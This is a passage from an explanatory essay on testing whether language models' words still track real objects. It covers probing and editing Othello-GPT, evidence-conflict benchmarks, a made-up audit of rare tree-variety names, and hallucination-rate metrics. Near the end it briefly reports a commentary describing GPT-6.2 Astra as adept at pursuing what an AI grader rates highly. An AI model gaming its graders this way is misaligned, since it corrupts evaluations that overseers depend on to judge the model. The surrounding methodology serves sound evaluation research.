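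The best new evidence for convergence comes from changing a model's internal states. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed for each word the direction in a model's internal states that most strongly promotes that word in the output. Using 1,446 words that were not part of the test, they found a rotation that aligned a language model's directions with those of Qwen3-VL, a model that also takes images as input. They subtracted the language model's "dog" direction from its "elephant" direction, rotated the result and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal representation of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant. When they changed the representation of only one half of a picture with two dogs, the model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, compared with 0.05% without the change.

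Qwen3-VL had learned from text as well as pictures, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. In these classifiers, the rotated directions had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions, and two thirds of the gain went equally to related categories. Image models trained without category labels showed no such match, although their internal states resembled those of language models. Some of the shared structure may therefore come from the categories people use to sort pictures.

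Even if the representations in language and image models converged completely, that wouldn't establish that a language model's words refer to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a mapping between two structured sets is too easy to find to determine what either is about, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a similar objection to the hypothesis. The research is still useful as evidence about what text leaves out. Language models seem to learn the same broad categories as image models but arrange the items within them differently. Photographs are therefore more likely to help a model distinguish two species of elm than to help it distinguish elms from cars. Rare, specific details of this kind are also the first to disappear when models learn from other models' text.

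### When models write the captions and draw the pictures

Pictures can bring in new information only if they and their captions depend on real things. Models write a large share of new web pages, so they presumably write many of the captions there too. Developers and researchers also use models to write captions deliberately. Koepke and colleagues, for example, had Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs. Agreement between the language models and the image models rose with description length, but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. By one measure of the overall arrangement, it stayed at 51% to 58% of the level between two image models.

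A model-written caption is still better than model-written text about elms in general, because it can depend on the tree in the photograph. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of elms and hornbeams, and the captioning model writes "elm" for 90% of the elms and 20% of the hornbeams. Its sensitivity, d, is 0.7, but 18% of the photographs captioned "elm" show hornbeams. A second model that learns from these captions may repeat the mistake when it writes captions for the next collection. If the first model writes a safer caption, such as "a tree in a park", the second model learns nothing about the word "elm" from the photographs.

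People can repair this kind of damage if they keep the photographs. A botanist can check a caption against the photographed leaves years later and correct it, but could not work out a leaf's shape from a wrong description alone.

A generated picture doesn't allow this, because there was no tree. It may still contain information about elms that the image generator learned from photographs, but a leaf with an even base could be the generator's mistake. Text can also determine much of what a picture shows. Murphy and Brostow prompted the image generator SDXL for one object and added directions for a second object, which they had taken from text-only language models and rotated. SDXL drew the second object in 55% of the images. If developers pair such pictures with model-written captions, both the word and the picture come from models, and the deference is still circular.

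Simulated training scenes have a similar weakness, because a programmer's rules determine how a simulated cup slips. If those rules are wrong, more practice in the simulation only teaches the robot to rely on the error, and someone has to test the robot with a real cup to discover the problem.

### What a camera can show

A photograph of an elm is an excellent source if a botanist identified the tree, because the camera records the tree directly, without a description or language model in between. The label "elm" still depends on the botanist's identification. Satellite images of the 2026 storm are an equally good source, but many storms look alike, so a model needs each image's date and position to connect it with the right name. A news photograph of a flooded street could show another storm or come from an image generator.

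Pictures depend heavily on how things look and hardly at all on anything else. A photograph of an elm would have been different if the tree had lost its leaves, but not if a disease had infected its roots without visible symptoms. No picture shows a prime number. A drawing can show that seven dots don't form a rectangle with more than one row, but pictures of 119 and 127 scattered dots look much the same, even though only 127 is prime. Harnad could say that "prime" gets its meaning indirectly, through words such as "group" and "equal" that a learner can connect with things they handle, but a model would still have to do the division to tell which number is prime.

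Training a model to match images with captions rewards it for using whatever distinguishes one caption from the others in the batch. For a photo of an elm in a park, that may be the park rather than the tree. Developers can reduce this problem by putting elms, beeches and hornbeams in the same batch. A robot is less able to use such shortcuts if it is rewarded only when a real cup moves. But its training covers only the words for things it handles, such as "cup" and "shelf", and few robots handle elms.

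## Testing whether a model's words still track their objects

A developer who has added an outside signal, such as botanists' corrections or a reward for accurate forecasts, still has to check whether it worked. No test measures reference directly, because philosophers disagree about what reference is. But researchers can edit a model's internal states, change the evidence it reads, ask about names that appear on few pages, and count its mistakes.

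### Editing the board inside a model

Board games make a good first test because a program can work out the true position after any series of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The training data contained only lists of squares such as C5, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible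 opening moves.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from the model. These small classifiers take the model's internal numbers as input and predict whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe trained on an untrained model.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore chose an altered board, B′, in which one square was different, and changed the model's internal vector x in small steps until the probe read B′ from it:

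x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far it is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit in later layers because otherwise the model partly restored the old board.

If the model uses this internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on B′. In 1,000 test cases, its predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. Scored against B′, the predictions from before the edit contained 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, B′ was a position that could never arise in a real game, so the model can't have learned the right moves from an example. The edit still reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

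Probes can fail because researchers look for the wrong categories. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model encodes squares as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked with these categories, and adding a simple vector was enough to control the model's moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to chess, where a linear probe has to sort each square into one of 13 states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour).

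*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the Othello board encoded in Othello-GPT causes the model's predictions. The evidence for this is strong, but it doesn't settle what the encoded board is about. A program generated the training games without any physical board, so the model's states can at most be about positions in an abstract game. Othello-GPT is therefore a better guide to words for abstract things, such as "prime number", than to words for physical things, such as "elm".

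### Looking for the same thing in ordinary language models

A model trained on ordinary text may not keep an internal record like this. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how models handle descriptions of boxes whose contents change. The models tended to combine the relevant parts of the text only when asked about a box, instead of updating a record of all the boxes after every change. A researcher looking for a running record to edit would find none, even if the model's answers were right.

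Models can also reach the same kind of answer by different routes. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) used two-step tasks, such as finding the opposite of a word and then translating it into Spanish. The researchers used activation patching, which here meant copying internal states from one task into another. Patching had clearly different effects on the answers depending on whether the result of the first step was readable inside the model or the model seemed to go straight to the final answer. Even when that result was readable, patching had smaller effects when the task was to name the headquarters or chief executive of the company behind a product. These tasks are the closest to ordinary reference, since they are about real companies and people.

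*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) proposes that patching works by changing which item fills which role, such as which tree is the one in the garden. In the language model OLMo-2-13B, patches built from this description alone had nearly the same effects as ordinary patches.

To apply the method to "elm", a researcher could train a probe to tell whether the tree in a story is an elm or a beech, then edit the model's state from beech to elm. If the edit changes only the tree's name, the state is probably about the word. If the model also mentions lopsided leaves and Dutch elm disease, the state connects much of what the model has learned about elms. But the model learned all of this from text, so the test can't show whether the text was right or whether it was based on anyone's observation of real trees.

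### Changing the evidence

Another kind of test changes what the model reads without changing the model. The researcher takes a question the model can already answer, adds a passage that supports a different answer, and checks which answer the model gives. *FIDES* (2026) does this by replacing names in passages with plausible but wrong ones, using 8,000 questions from each of two standard collections. It asks each question with and without the passage. Every model gets the passage directly, so a poor search can't explain why it ignores the evidence.

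The researcher also has to check how the model answers without the passage, because a model that adopts the passage's answer may have had no answer of its own. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) asks each of five models every question five times without a passage and keeps only the questions that all five models answer accurately enough.

Models don't always follow the evidence they are given. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) created 1,100 pairs of passages by replacing every mention of the right answer with a false one, then combined one version of a passage with reasoning written for the other. On one set of questions, in one of the two mismatched conditions, the small model Qwen3-4B followed the reasoning over the passage 81.8% of the time. This matters for agents because an agent on a long task reads a lot of its own earlier text and might keep relying on it after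 the facts have changed.

A test's result can also depend on the instructions in the prompt. *FutureBench* (2026) includes prompts meant to protect models from misleading passages. One says that if a passage contradicts what the model knows, "the context is likely wrong". This helps against misinformation, but if a model's training text described the elms in a hedgerow as alive, the instruction would also lead it to reject an accurate report that disease had killed them.

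A test that only counted how often a model follows the passage would give a perfect score to a model that accepts every passage. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) therefore separates correction, where the model was wrong and the passage is right, from resistance, where the model was right and the passage is wrong. If a model adopts the passage's answer in 90% of both kinds of case, the difference between the two rates is zero, just as d is zero for a judge who approves every fluent claim. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports a direction in models' internal states that steers them between sources in several kinds of conflict. A model that follows a passage about elms may therefore do so mostly because of a general tendency to follow passages.

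Even a good score shows only that the answer depends on the passage. The answer also depends on the tree only if whoever wrote the passage based it on the tree. These tests also exclude most rare names, because the researchers select facts that models know well.

### Sampling names from a register

Rare names need a separate test because they are the first to disappear when models learn from other models. The names should come from records that people or instruments made, such as a herbarium's specimen labels or a weather service's list of storms, because questions taken from web pages would mostly be about names that are still common there. Suppose a register lists 1,000 plants, and 50 of them account for 95% of the mentions online. A random sample of 100 mentions will include about five of the other 950 plants, while a random sample of 100 names from the register will include about 95.

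*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* comes fairly close to this procedure. It contains 6,471 facts sampled from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. But a language model then rewrote the facts, which could introduce the errors the test should detect. Taking both the question and the answer directly from the record would be safer.

The tester then puts the same questions to each new generation of a model. Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 names right and its successor gets 74, losing ten names the first model got right and gaining four it got wrong. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time, so the decline may be chance. A loss of 20 names and a gain of four would be convincing evidence of a decline. The tester should also count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, to distinguish names the model no longer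 recognizes from names it describes incorrectly.

On the chain view, a model that knows nothing about a rare plant can still refer to it, as Luke refers to Peano. Failing this test therefore shows that information has been lost, but not that the plant's name has stopped referring to it. Passing is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorised the register.

### What an error rate measures

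Error rates are much easier to find than results on rare names. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual questions in subjects such as law, health and engineering. Models answer without documents or tools, and the instructions tell them that declining is better than being wrong. One of the reported scores is the hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

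This formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The table shows results from autumn 2026, reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
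|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly. A lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of questions correctly and Gemini 4 Carbon 58%. On a test of 3,000 questions, Argon would give about 60 wrong answers and Carbon about 140, but Carbon would also give 300 more correct ones.

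The result also depends heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the hallucination rate OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the model's announcement. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model was 50%. Comparing these figures requires knowing which questions each test used and what it counted as a failure.

These rates don't measure whether words have lost their reference, because a false answer usually presupposes that its words refer to something. One of Jackson and colleagues' questions is about the heating value of coal coke, a fuel made from coal. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and their example of a wrong one is 28.0 million. The wrong answer is wrong only if "coal coke" still means coal coke. A model could also reach a rate of zero by declining every question, without its words becoming any better connected to the world.

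If a model's answers about elms are consistently false of elms but true of oaks, its word "elm" may now refer to oaks, at least on Evans's account. A tester should therefore count the wrong answers and also check whether they fit some other object.

### An audit of 200 names

The following audit combines these tests. The register and all the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an office registers new varieties of trees. Its inspectors grow each variety for several years and describe it in a paper report that nobody has put online. The auditor picks 200 names at random from three groups:

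- 80 varieties that the office registered before 2022
- 80 that it registered after 2022, which both people and models have described online
- 40 that appear online only in model-written pages

Detectors are too unreliable to define the last group alone, so the auditor also traces where each page's claims came from.

For every name, the auditor looks for a feature on which the inspector and the model-written pages disagree. For example, the inspector may report that the leaves turn red in autumn, while most of the pages describe them as turning yellow. Red is then the inspector's answer, and yellow is the copied answer. Choosing features this way makes the questions unusually hard, so the scores don't measure the model's general accuracy.

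The model first answers without any documents and may decline. It then answers with the inspector's report in its input. The table shows what the auditor might find in two cases, one where the model's use of the names depends on the trees and one where it depends only on what other models have written. In each cell, the first number is how many of the model's answers match the inspector's, the second is how many match the copied answers, and the third is how many match neither, including refusals.

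| Group | Depends on the trees: no report | Depends on the trees: with report | Depends on models' text: no report | Depends on models' text: with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 (80) | 60 / 8 / 12 | 77 / 2 / 1 | 22 / 50 / 8 | 30 / 46 / 4 |
| After 2022 (80) | 44 / 10 / 26 | 76 / 3 / 1 | 8 / 64 / 8 | 18 / 58 / 4 |
| Model-written pages only (40) | 1 / 7 / 32 | 37 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 36 / 4 | 5 / 33 / 2 |

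The 40 names from model-written pages are the most revealing. The model has received no information from the inspectors about these varieties, so if it keeps track of where its information comes from, it should mostly decline to answer until it is given the report. If it gives the inspector's answer for 20 of them without the report, the auditor should suspect that the register leaked into the training data.

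The auditor then changes "red" to "purple" in the reports and asks again. The answer should change to "purple" if the model uses the report, but will stay "red" if it relies only on its memory of the variety. If the auditor can edit the model's internal states, they can also change the state for a tree's shape from upright to weeping. The model's advice on how close to a path to plant the tree should then change too.

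To test a particular anchor, the developer can add the inspectors' reports on a random half of the post-2022 varieties to the training data, and run the audit on versions of the model trained with and without them. If the model improves only on those 40 names, it has learned the reports and nothing more general. Small differences in groups of this size could easily be chance, such as a fall from 44 out of 80 to 40 in the next model, because a score of 44 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

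If the model repeats the copied answers, the names may still refer to the right trees. On the chain view, the answers are false statements about those trees. To find out whether a name has shifted to another variety, the auditor can ask more questions about it and compare the answers with every other entry in the register. Five questions are too few. If each has four equally likely answers, a random set of answers matches a given entry once in 1,024 times, so about two entries in a register of 2,000 varieties would match by chance. With ten questions, the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.002.

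### Contaminated questions and model graders

The auditor can't reuse the same questions once they get out. Someone may publish them with the results, and a crawler may collect them for the next model to learn from. Running the test on a company's servers also gives the company a copy. Even if the questions stay secret, developers may train on similar ones, or the office may put its reports online, where models will summarise them. The auditor should therefore keep some names in reserve and test each generation on new names as well as a fixed set for comparison.

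Keeping some test questions private makes it easier to detect whether models were trained on the public ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions on average, so publishing them doesn't seem to have raised scores. But this comparison can't detect training on similar questions, which would raise both scores equally.

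Changes to the test can also look like changes in the models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that improved grading had slightly raised scores on several tests. Later, removing questions that had become too easy lowered most models' scores on AA-Omniscience. A developer comparing generations has to run the old and new models on the same version of the test.

Language models often write the test questions and grade the answers, which brings back the circularity that the tests are supposed to detect. For the original AA-Omniscience, a model-based agent wrote, filtered and revised the questions using authoritative sources, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human grading better than three other models did. It needs little knowledge of its own because it compares each answer with a reference answer. Grading without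 a reference answer is riskier, because the grader may have learned the same mistake from the same pages as the model it is grading. In the audit, such a grader would mark "yellow" as correct. Models can also learn which answers get high grades. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at going after what an AI grader will rate highly.

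Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a separate test of office work that uses panels of three models from different companies, meant to reduce bias towards a grader's own model family. Only one member of the panel decides each case, so the others can't correct its mistakes. The tree audit can mostly avoid graders, because a program can compare "red" with the inspector's answer. Where an answer needs judgment, a person who doesn't know which model wrote it can check it against the paper report.
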